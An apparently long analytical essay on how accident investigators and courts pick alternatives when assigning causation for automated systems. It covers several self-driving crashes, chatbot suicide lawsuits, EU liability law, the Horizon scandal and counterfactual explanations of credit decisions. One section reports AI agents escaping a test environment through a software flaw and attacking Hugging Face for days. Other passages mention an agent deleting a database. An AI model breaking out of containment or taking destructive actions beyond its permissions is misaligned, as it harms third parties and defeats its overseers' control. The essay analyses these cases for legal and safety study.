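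The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Its six recommendations, however, went to Uber, federal and state authorities, and an association of state vehicle regulators. Readers who see only the probable cause will blame the operator, while those who see only the recommendations will blame the organisations. The two are consistent because the probable cause concerns the person whose job was to intervene that night, and the recommendations concern what would protect the next pedestrian. The NTSB could have prevented some confusion by stating the foil for each.

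### Cruise and the intended behaviour

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with a Nissan, throwing her into the lane of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, run by General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent called its review independent, though it relied on information Cruise supplied.

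Exponent explained the collision and the dragging against different foils. For the dragging, the foil was what Cruise had designed the car to do after a frontal collision of this kind, which was to make an emergency stop and stay put. Instead, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then set off to pull over, because its software had wrongly located the impact on the car's side. Exponent called this mislocation the root cause and listed a map error as a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to go, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. Going by Exponent's description, correcting either error would have kept the car still, so the foil gives no reason to rank one above the other.

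Intended behaviour makes a convenient foil because the developer has usually written it down. Few official documents state the foil as plainly as the account of the Cruise recall by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the recall concerned cars that might pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

But investigators who use this foil can't find fault with the intention itself. If the impact really had been on the side, the same design would apparently have told the car to drive off after hitting a person. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote staff before moving. If investigators compare the car with one that waits, the decision to automate the pull-over explains the difference, and the misjudged side impact matters much less.

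For the collision, Exponent switched to comparing the Cruise car with a "reasonable human driver". It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. That is at least 3.1 seconds in total, but the Nissan struck the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, so with this foil, the Nissan's collision with her explains why the Cruise car hit her.

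A machine need not take 2 seconds to respond, however. Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had called for braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It didn't call for braking until 0.25 seconds before impact. Reacting the instant she landed would be a severe standard even for a computer, but the first collision had happened in view of the car's cameras two seconds earlier. If the foil is a car that responds to a crash in the next lane, the relevant difference is that Cruise's software never considered whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. Exponent wrote that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

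Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. In his account, Exponent treats the car as a highly proficient robot when it accelerates towards a woman in a crosswalk, relying on its prediction that she will be gone by the time it arrives. When the car loses track of her after the Nissan hits her, Exponent treats it as an immature robot and compares it with a human driver, who could not have reacted so fast. Koopman also objects to Quinn Emanuel's statement that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. He grants that this is narrowly true, but argues that robotaxis have to cope with other people's bad driving. Investigators can reasonably use separate foils for the collision and the dragging, but changing foils within one question is a problem when they choose whichever foil is most favourable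 to the client at each point.

Clients can also rule out a foil before an investigation begins. Neither investigation covered Cruise's wider safety practices, so neither could reach a finding like the NTSB's on Uber's safety culture. Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

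### Waymo and the modelled human driver

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

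If those figures are right, the human driver's car would have hit the child with more than five times the energy, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. This may well explain why her injuries were minor rather than serious, but it doesn't explain why the car hit her rather than missing her.

NHTSA's question is closer to the second. The notice opening its investigation (NHTSA, 2026) lists what a driver could have noticed beforehand: a school nearby at drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that the investigation will focus on whether the car exercised appropriate caution, and quotes the agency's plan to examine the system's "intended behavior" around schools. Exponent used Cruise's intended behaviour as the standard, whereas NHTSA is examining whether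 Waymo's intended behaviour may itself be at fault.

In Waymo's foil, an attentive driver in "this same situation" seems to arrive at the same 17 mph and differs from the car only in what happens after the child appears. In the other foil, a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March 3, places the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one, so the car was within the limit. But if it could slow from 17 mph to 6 in the distance available, the same braking would have stopped it from any speed below about 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). On these approximate figures, a car still doing 15 mph would probably not have hit the child.

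Waymo calls the model its own, so the company under investigation supplied the standard of comparison. Peer review lets other researchers judge the general method. To check the 14 mph figure, they would also need the inputs for this crash, such as the moment the child became visible and the reaction time Waymo assumed for its hypothetical driver. A car at 17 mph covers about six feet in a quarter of a second, so small changes in either input could change the result substantially.

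The Tempe investigation shows how wrong an input can be. On the video from the Uber car's forward-facing camera, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact, so anyone who modelled an attentive driver from that video would have concluded that the driver could not stop in time. But when police drove the same car to the site at the same time of night, an officer could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB used the real sight distance and published enough of its reasoning for others to redo the calculation. Exponent's model of a human driver is cruder but easy to check, because the review gives the reaction times and cites the research behind them.

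In March 2026 the NTSB was still determining the probable cause of the Santa Monica crash. If it produces its own model of a human driver, the public will be able to compare that model with Waymo's.

A human benchmark would be harder to build for the shop's AI agent. Researchers have measured drivers' reaction times for decades, but there is much less evidence on how often careful engineers delete the wrong database.

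### The objection from hindsight

Some safety scientists distrust "should have" statements altogether. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed a widely used method of accident analysis, warn that they invite hindsight bias. Once we know an accident happened, the action that would have prevented it looks obvious. Saying that someone should have taken that action also does not explain what they actually did. People usually do what makes sense to them given what they know and what they are trying to achieve. Unless investigators find out why it made sense, the next person in the same position will probably do the same thing.

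The Tempe case supports this. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that "in hindsight" Volvo's system was better able to detect the pedestrian. Uber had a serious reason to switch it off at the time, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Landsberg also asked why the operator would glance at her phone 23 times in three minutes, and answered that she had already made the same trip 73 times successfully. That explains her behaviour far better than saying she should have watched the road. It also suggests that replacing her would not have solved the problem, since people watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems.

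But "why did this make sense?" is also a contrastive question. For example, an investigator can ask why Uber switched off Volvo's braking rather than run both systems, and the answer is that they interfered with each other. The investigator can report both that answer and what would have saved the pedestrian, since neither replaces the other. The objection is strongest against a report with a single foil, especially when that foil is a more careful person at the end of the chain of events.

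Setting out several foils also makes hindsight easier to spot, because readers can ask whether anybody could have chosen each one before the crash. Uber clearly could have used a two-person crew, since it had done so until a few months earlier. It clearly could also have chosen software that allows for people crossing away from crosswalks, because it was already training its operators to expect them. Running Volvo's braking alongside Uber's software was at least technically possible, because after the crash Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

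The case for removing the one-second delay is less certain. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake by accepting too readily that an event was unforeseeable. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through a crash like the one in San Francisco. Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A pedestrian ending up in the car's lane after an incident in the next lane is a foreseeable hazard, even if nobody could have predicted her exact path over the Nissan.

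## What courts ask: would the harm have happened anyway?

An accident investigator can compare an event with as many alternatives as seem useful, but the rules of liability fix much of the comparison for a court hearing a claim for damages. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove both that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm would not have happened but for that failure. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a chapter of an online law textbook, gives the example of a driver who speeds through a pedestrian light in Harvard Square and hits nobody. If a careful driver hits a pedestrian there a few minutes later, the speeding driver owes nothing.

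A court decides whether the defendant was careless by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person. It decides causation by comparing what happened to the claimant with what would have happened if the defendant had been that careful. Suppose the developer of the shop's agent released a new version without testing it, but the usual tests would have missed the fault. The developer was careless, but the shop would have lost its records even if the developer had run those tests.

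In claims about defective products, courts often compare the product with another one. Florida's courts use two tests, which Tesla (2025) set out in a motion discussed below. Under the first, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury.

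The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists several situations in which judges override the but-for test. In cases like that of the two arsonists, they hold both people liable although neither fire was a but-for cause. They may also refuse to count something as a cause even though it passes the test, such as the speeding of a train that happens to pass a tree just as it falls. The train would have been somewhere else at a lawful speed, but judges may reject the speeding as a cause because going even faster would also have put the train somewhere else.

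Courts treat failures to act differently from actions. When either of two omissions would have been enough for the harm, courts mostly hold nobody liable. This could matter for AI agents. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking for confirmation, and the engineer in charge approves every request without reading it. Neither party's failure made a difference by itself, because the engineer would have approved the deletion if asked, and a more careful engineer would have had no request to refuse.

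### Which lawful alternative?

The but-for test removes the defendant's act without specifying what replaces it. If a defendant destroyed a ship's life preserver and a sailor then drowned, we could imagine that the life preserver stayed on its hook, or that heavy seas destroyed it instead. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the law already replaces the defendant's act with lawful conduct, and the harm with an outcome that is better for the claimant. He therefore proposes asking whether the claimant would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully.

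That settles the sailor's case, because a lawful defendant leaves the life preserver alone. It is less helpful when the defendant had several ways to obey the law. *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent, 2009) describes *The Empire Jamaica*, a case in which a ship's owners broke the law by hiring an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. The court held that the breach did not cause the damage. The pilot was generally competent, and a licence would not have kept him awake. Schaffer (2005) had used the case to support his view, with a licensed pilot as the lawful alternative. But the owners could also have obeyed the law by keeping the ship in port, where it would not have crashed. Asking what would have happened if they had acted lawfully therefore gives opposite answers, depending on which lawful alternative is chosen.

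Broadbent's solution is to limit the foil to what the duty required, so claimants cannot pick a particular way of meeting the duty that suits them. The ship's owners had no duty to stay in port, so the claimants could not use staying in port as the foil. On this view, choosing the foil is a question of law, and whether the breach made a difference relative to it is a question of fact that the parties can settle with evidence.

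Broadbent's rule works for the ship, but it could help a company that has many ways to comply. Suppose a developer could have met its duty either by making the agent ask for confirmation, which would have saved the data, or by printing a warning in the manual, which nobody would have read. Under the rule, a claimant who relies on the confirmation loses because they have chosen one way of meeting the duty. Design-defect law is easier on claimants here because they can name the alternative design themselves, provided it is reasonable.

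Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, would go much further. He worries that the usual requirement is so hard to satisfy that it weakens the incentive to take care. For a speeding driver, he proposes asking whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. Under this test, the owners of the *Empire Jamaica* would have had to pay. So would a careless AI company in almost every case involving its product, even if a carefully built product would have done the same harm. The test may be a good deterrent, but it can't be used to establish whether the carelessness made a difference.

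### Four cars Tesla could have built

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

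That makes McGee's inattention a but-for cause, but an event can have several. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that a differently designed car would also have prevented the crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the ruling that sent the case to a jury, and Tesla's post-trial motion gives the company's side.

| The alternative car | What supported the comparison | Tesla's reply |
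|---|---|---|
| Autopilot works only on suitable roads | Tesla's own instructions told drivers to use it only on divided, limited-access highways | McGee knew this road and its stop sign, and would have driven recklessly anyway |
| A camera checks that the driver is watching the road | The car relied on detecting hands on the wheel, which owners had learned to fake | McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and nothing showed that a camera would have made him look up |
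| Autopilot stays off for longer after a driver ignores its alerts | McGee had triggered the lockout 23 times in three months, once on this drive, and could clear it by putting the car in park | The claim that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash was speculation |
| The car brakes for obstacles outside its lane | The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have included this | No car sold in 2019 could have done it in these conditions |

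Only the last of these cars would have prevented the crash without any help from McGee. The others depend on how he would have driven with more alerts, or with Autopilot off. Tesla pointed out that he had stopped at the same sign dozens of times. If we compare that evening with his other drives home, the dropped phone is the obvious reason he didn't stop. The plaintiffs wanted to compare his car with a different one on the same evening. They needed to show that a driver who couldn't rely on Autopilot would have left the phone on the floor, or at least glanced up. This is plausible, but much harder to test than whether a brake would have stopped the car.

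In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide those over the design and the warnings, according to a later order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Singleton Schreiber (2025), a law firm relaying a Reuters report, says she found enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries and held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible.

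In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), and the other 33% to the company. These percentages divide responsibility among parties whose conduct contributed to the crash. If the 33% were instead the chance that Autopilot caused the crash, Tesla should have won, because the plaintiffs had to show that causation was more likely than not. The percentages also determined Tesla's share of the compensation. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owed him 33% of that, or $23.1 million. It also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

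The jury didn't have to choose among the theories to decide that Tesla should pay, so the verdict doesn't show which alternative version of the car the jurors had in mind. Tesla argued that it was entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories was unsupported by the evidence, because nobody could tell which of them the jury had accepted. An engineer couldn't tell from the verdict whether the company should add a camera, restrict the roads where the system can be used, or lengthen the lockout.

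The parties also fought over evidence. The plaintiffs wanted the car's "collision snapshot", which, according to The Spokesman-Review, showed what the cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon. Tesla had claimed that the data could not be found. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), quoting *The Washington Post*, reports that a hacker working with the plaintiffs' lawyers found it within minutes in a copy of the car's computer. It was marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla says that the data was never deleted and that the judge found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. She still let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew the design was defective.

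If the cameras detected the parked car and the woman beside it, the Tesla failed to brake because of how its software handled that information, which makes it easier to believe that the plaintiffs' alternative design would have stopped the car. Tesla's later treatment of the file may reflect badly on the company, but it does not show whether another design would have prevented the crash.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August. One argument on appeal concerns which foils a court may use. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition of business groups objects to any duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. If the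 appeals court agrees, a plaintiff could compare a car only with ones already on sale. That would make claims about new kinds of AI product harder to make, because their makers could all leave out the same safeguard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

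### When the harm passes through somebody's decision

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep children attached to them, without adequate age checks or protection from sexual content. Her foil was an app without those features, or one that kept children out. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore pursue the comparison with a safer app, but before a jury considered it, Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January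 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a suit of this kind, alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. The Raines have a fairly specific foil in mind, a chatbot that ends a conversation about self-harm. They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that no conversation was stopped as a result. If that is right, stopping those conversations would have required a different response to the flags but no new method of detection.

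In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its protections. These referrals can support either side, since they may show that he would not have heeded any warning or that a warning was a poor substitute for ending the conversation.

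In such a case, a court has to establish that a different design would have changed what the chatbot wrote, and that this would have changed what the boy did. An expert could test the first link by restarting the same model from the same point in the conversation with the proposed safeguard added, and counting how often its reply changed. Nobody can do the same with a person, so even if the safeguard ended the conversation every time, the harder part of the but-for question, what the boy would have done, would still be open. The PocketOS deletion was simpler in this respect because the agent itself sent the command that did the damage.

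Bloomberg Law reported that California's attorney general felt "encouraged" by steps OpenAI took after the suit. Product changes made after a lawsuit could suggest that a better alternative was available, but US federal courts generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. California's courts have allowed such evidence in strict-liability claims. An engineer would always look at the changes, whether or not a court admitted them as evidence.

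### California's foreseeable break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is separate from but-for causation, since a company may foresee a harm that it could not have prevented. Nobody can work out what adequate safeguards would have changed until those safeguards are specified.

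One possible foil is the same test with the usual safeguards on. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that a group of other states accused OpenAI of running the evaluation without its normal safeguards. To use this foil, someone would have to rerun the test with those safeguards and see whether the agents still tried to get out.

Another is a test environment that the agents could not leave. The states' letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes an escape through a software vulnerability, which KQED reports was previously unknown. OpenAI could argue that nobody can foresee an unknown flaw. The natural reply is that a company testing how well its models hack should expect them to find *some* flaw, even if it cannot predict which one. The result may depend on how narrowly the court describes the event, much as Cruise's staff could call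 a crash unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail.

A third comparison is with a company that noticed sooner. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, the hacking lasted for days and OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained it. Faster detection could have shortened the attack but would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, so slow detection may be a but-for cause of only part of the damage. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records, which anyone would need to test these comparisons. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

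### Who loses when nobody knows

Often there is no good evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and then whoever has to prove the point ordinarily loses. In *New York Central v. Grimstad*, a New York case about a drowned bargeman, the railroad had failed to provide life preservers. Nobody could say whether anyone would have thought to use one, thrown it in time, and thrown it far enough, and in 1920 a federal appeals court ruled for the railroad. Under Florida's particularly clear version of this rule, which Tesla quoted in its motion, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

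This can be harsh when the defendant's own wrong makes the question hard to answer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's highest court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. In the English case *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Doctors could not establish which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords let the workers recover damages from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Some courts have instead made the defendant pay a share of the damages that matches the statistical probability of causation (Puppe and Wright, 2016).

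The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, writes some of these solutions into legislation. Member states must adopt it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order for relevant evidence in the defendant's possession. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could help when the evidence is thousands of pages of an agent's logs.

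Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But it tells courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
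| The causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| A defect, the causal link, or both | Even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these. The last row will probably matter most for AI. The directive's preamble adds that a claimant can show excessive difficulty without explaining how an AI system works or why its workings make causation hard to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the directive leaves national courts to decide how likely it must be.

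The directive would not help the invented shop or PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with a presumption of causation for claims based on fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

English criminal courts have applied the opposite presumption. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Judges then applied the common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

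Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches after its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Each prosecution depended on the answer to a contrastive question: why did the accounts show a shortfall rather than balance? Somebody had taken money, somebody had made a mistake, or the software was wrong. Courts presumed that the software was working unless the defendant could produce evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held most of that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of Horizon's data before her trial but did not get it, and she went to prison in 2010.

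In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025.

Some presumption that machines work properly is hard to avoid, since courts can't examine the reliability of every breathalyser and till at trial. But the presumption suits an AI agent badly. An accounting program that reports a nonexistent shortfall is clearly malfunctioning, whereas a language model can produce a false statement while every part of it works as built. Presuming that the model was "working" would give a court very little basis for deciding whether to believe its output.

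### Can a rate prove a single case?

Replay experiments could give courts evidence they rarely have, by counting how often the harm occurs when the same actor faces the same situation again without the alleged fault. Civil cases usually require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the harm. When the fault more than doubles the rate of harm, the lower limit on the probability of necessity (the chance that the harm would not have happened without the fault) is above 50%. Some American courts already use a similar threshold for drugs and chemicals. In 1995, for example, the federal appeals court in *Daubert* required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

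Three pairs of rates used earlier show how oddly this threshold can work.

| Harmful runs with the fault | Harmful runs without it | Chance that the fault was necessary, given harm | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 75% to 100% | Yes |
| 2% | 0.1% | At least 95% | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% | No |

Every victim of the fault in the middle row can prove causation, though it adds fewer than two harmful runs in every 100, while no victim of the fault in the last row can, though it adds 30. A developer who thought only about lawsuits would therefore fix the smaller problem first. Making the defendant pay in proportion to the probability that the fault caused the harm would remove this distortion, but it would also compensate many people whom the fault did not harm and give those it did harm less than full compensation.

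Many lawyers object that a rate for a group cannot prove what happened to one member of it. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off course at night in Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run a route on that street. The state's highest court held that favourable odds were not enough. One defence of the decision is that her evidence would have been the same if another company's bus had done it.

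A developer's average failure rate, measured on thousands of unrelated tasks, looks much like the bus licence. A replay from the transcript of the actual incident is more specific, because it uses the same model, instructions and files, and a different incident would have produced different numbers. But the objection still partly applies, because the replay's failure rate would be the same whether the missing warning would have prevented the failure in this particular run or the run would have gone wrong anyway.

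In the bus case, better evidence might have been available, because somebody owned the bus and a more thorough investigation might have found out who. But if two replays of an AI incident start from the same point and differ only in the random numbers used to pick words, there may be nothing further about the incident to discover. A court that insisted on individual proof would then be demanding evidence that doesn't exist, and a developer could escape liability because its product behaves randomly. The court would do better to accept the rate as evidence, provided that the replay reproduces the conditions of the incident, and let the developer point to anything that made this run different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "lost chance" test that fits such cases well, since the act need only have been necessary for the *chance* of harm to be what it was.

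Sometimes even a good experiment can't settle whether a warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If an agent does harm in 50% of runs without a warning and in 30% with one, the chance that the warning would have prevented a given harm is somewhere between 40% and 100%. Under Florida's rule, a claimant with no other evidence would probably lose, because she has not shown that the chance is above one half. Under Article 10 of the EU directive, a court would have to presume a causal link if it found proof excessively difficult and thought the link likely on the evidence as a whole. The developer would then have to show that the warning would have made no difference.

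## Why this person was refused and a similar one was not

People turned down by a bank, an employer or a benefits office usually want to know why. If software made or shaped the decision, they may be asking any of three questions. The law often treats these questions separately, and a company can answer one truthfully while leaving the person mistaken about another.

| What she may be asking | What she compares her refusal with | What it takes to answer |
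|---|---|---|
| What would I have had to change to be accepted? | Her own application, accepted | Her file and the rule the software applied |
| Why did you refuse me and accept my neighbour? | The neighbour's acceptance | Both files and the rule |
| Would you have accepted me if I had been born here? | Her own application, with only a protected trait changed | Her file, the rule, and a view of what else would change with the trait |

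A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

### One refusal, many true explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed what has become the usual way to explain why a person was refused. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different about the person for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have made the loan if he had earned £45,000. The lender doesn't have to explain how its software works, which helps when the software is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

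Suppose a bank scores loan applicants like this and accepts anyone with at least 40 points:

- 1 point for every £1,000 of yearly income
- minus 1 point for every £1,000 of debt
- 2 points for every year at the current address
- minus 5 points for anyone born abroad

One applicant earns £40,000, owes £6,000, has lived at her address for three years and was born abroad. She scores 40 − 6 + 6 − 5 = 35, and the bank refuses her. Any of these changes would have been enough by itself:

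| The change | Could she make it? |
|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 instead of £40,000 | Perhaps, with a better job |
| Debts of £1,000 instead of £6,000 | Only if she can find £5,000 |
| Six years at her address instead of three | Only by staying put for three more years |
| Born in the country instead of abroad | No |

She could also combine changes, for example by earning £2,000 more and repaying £3,000. Wachter and colleagues would ideally report the smallest change, but that requires deciding whether £5,000 more income is a smaller change than three more years at her address. They suggest dividing each change by the amount that item typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by £10,000, debts by £2,500 and time at an address by four years, the three single changes measure 0.5, 2 and 0.75, so the bank would tell her about her income. If incomes typically vary by only £5,000,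 the income change measures 1, and the bank would tell her about her address instead.

This measure divides each change by the typical variation, which is a median. If most applicants were born in the country, the median for birthplace is zero, and the formula cannot divide by it. Someone at the bank then has to choose another number. If that number is small enough, a change of birthplace will count as so large that no explanation the bank sends will mention it.

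Even useful advice can go wrong, because the method changes one item and holds the others fixed. If the applicant moves to another town for a job that pays £5,000 more, she loses her three years at the address. Her new score is 45 − 6 + 0 − 5 = 34, which is worse than before. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such connections but consider it useful anyway, partly because it is very hard to model accurately how the facts of someone's life affect each other. They also recommend giving people several explanations rather than only the smallest change.

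*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that no method can have every desirable property. For example, no method can always find an answer, cite only facts already in the person's file, and guarantee that changing those facts in any way would reverse the decision. Citing the applicant's income of £40,000 would fail the last condition, because an income of £41,000 would not have reversed her refusal. Nearly all existing methods avoid this conflict by naming specific new values that would reverse the decision for this person if everything else stayed the same.

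### The neighbour's file

The applicant's neighbour also earns £40,000 and has also lived at his address for three years. He owes £4,000 and was born in the country, so he scores 42. The bank accepted him and refused her because of her birthplace. With his birthplace, she would have had exactly 40 points and passed. His smaller debts also raised his score, but with his debts and her own birthplace she would have had 37 points and still failed.

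*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) formalises such comparisons as a separate problem from changing one person's data. A solution identifies what is particular to each person and what they share, with the shared part as large as possible. Here, the two neighbours have the same income and time at the address, and both have debts of between £4,000 and £6,000. Among people who fit that description, the bank refuses everyone born abroad and accepts everyone else.

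The answer depends on which neighbour the applicant is compared with. Suppose another woman on the street was also born abroad and has the same debts and time at her address, but earns £46,000. The bank accepts her with 41 points, so the difference is now income. If the bank chooses the comparison, it can choose somebody who shares the trait that the customer suspects led to the refusal.

The bank can also avoid the subject by answering only the first question. It can truthfully tell the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough, while concealing that it deducted five points for her birthplace. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

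One study used a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admissions test scores. For each of five students, it calculated which changes to these inputs would have produced an average prediction. The changes for the two Black students included race as well as test scores. Those for the three white students included only test scores, although the same network had made all five predictions. A white student who saw only his own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race affected the predictions.

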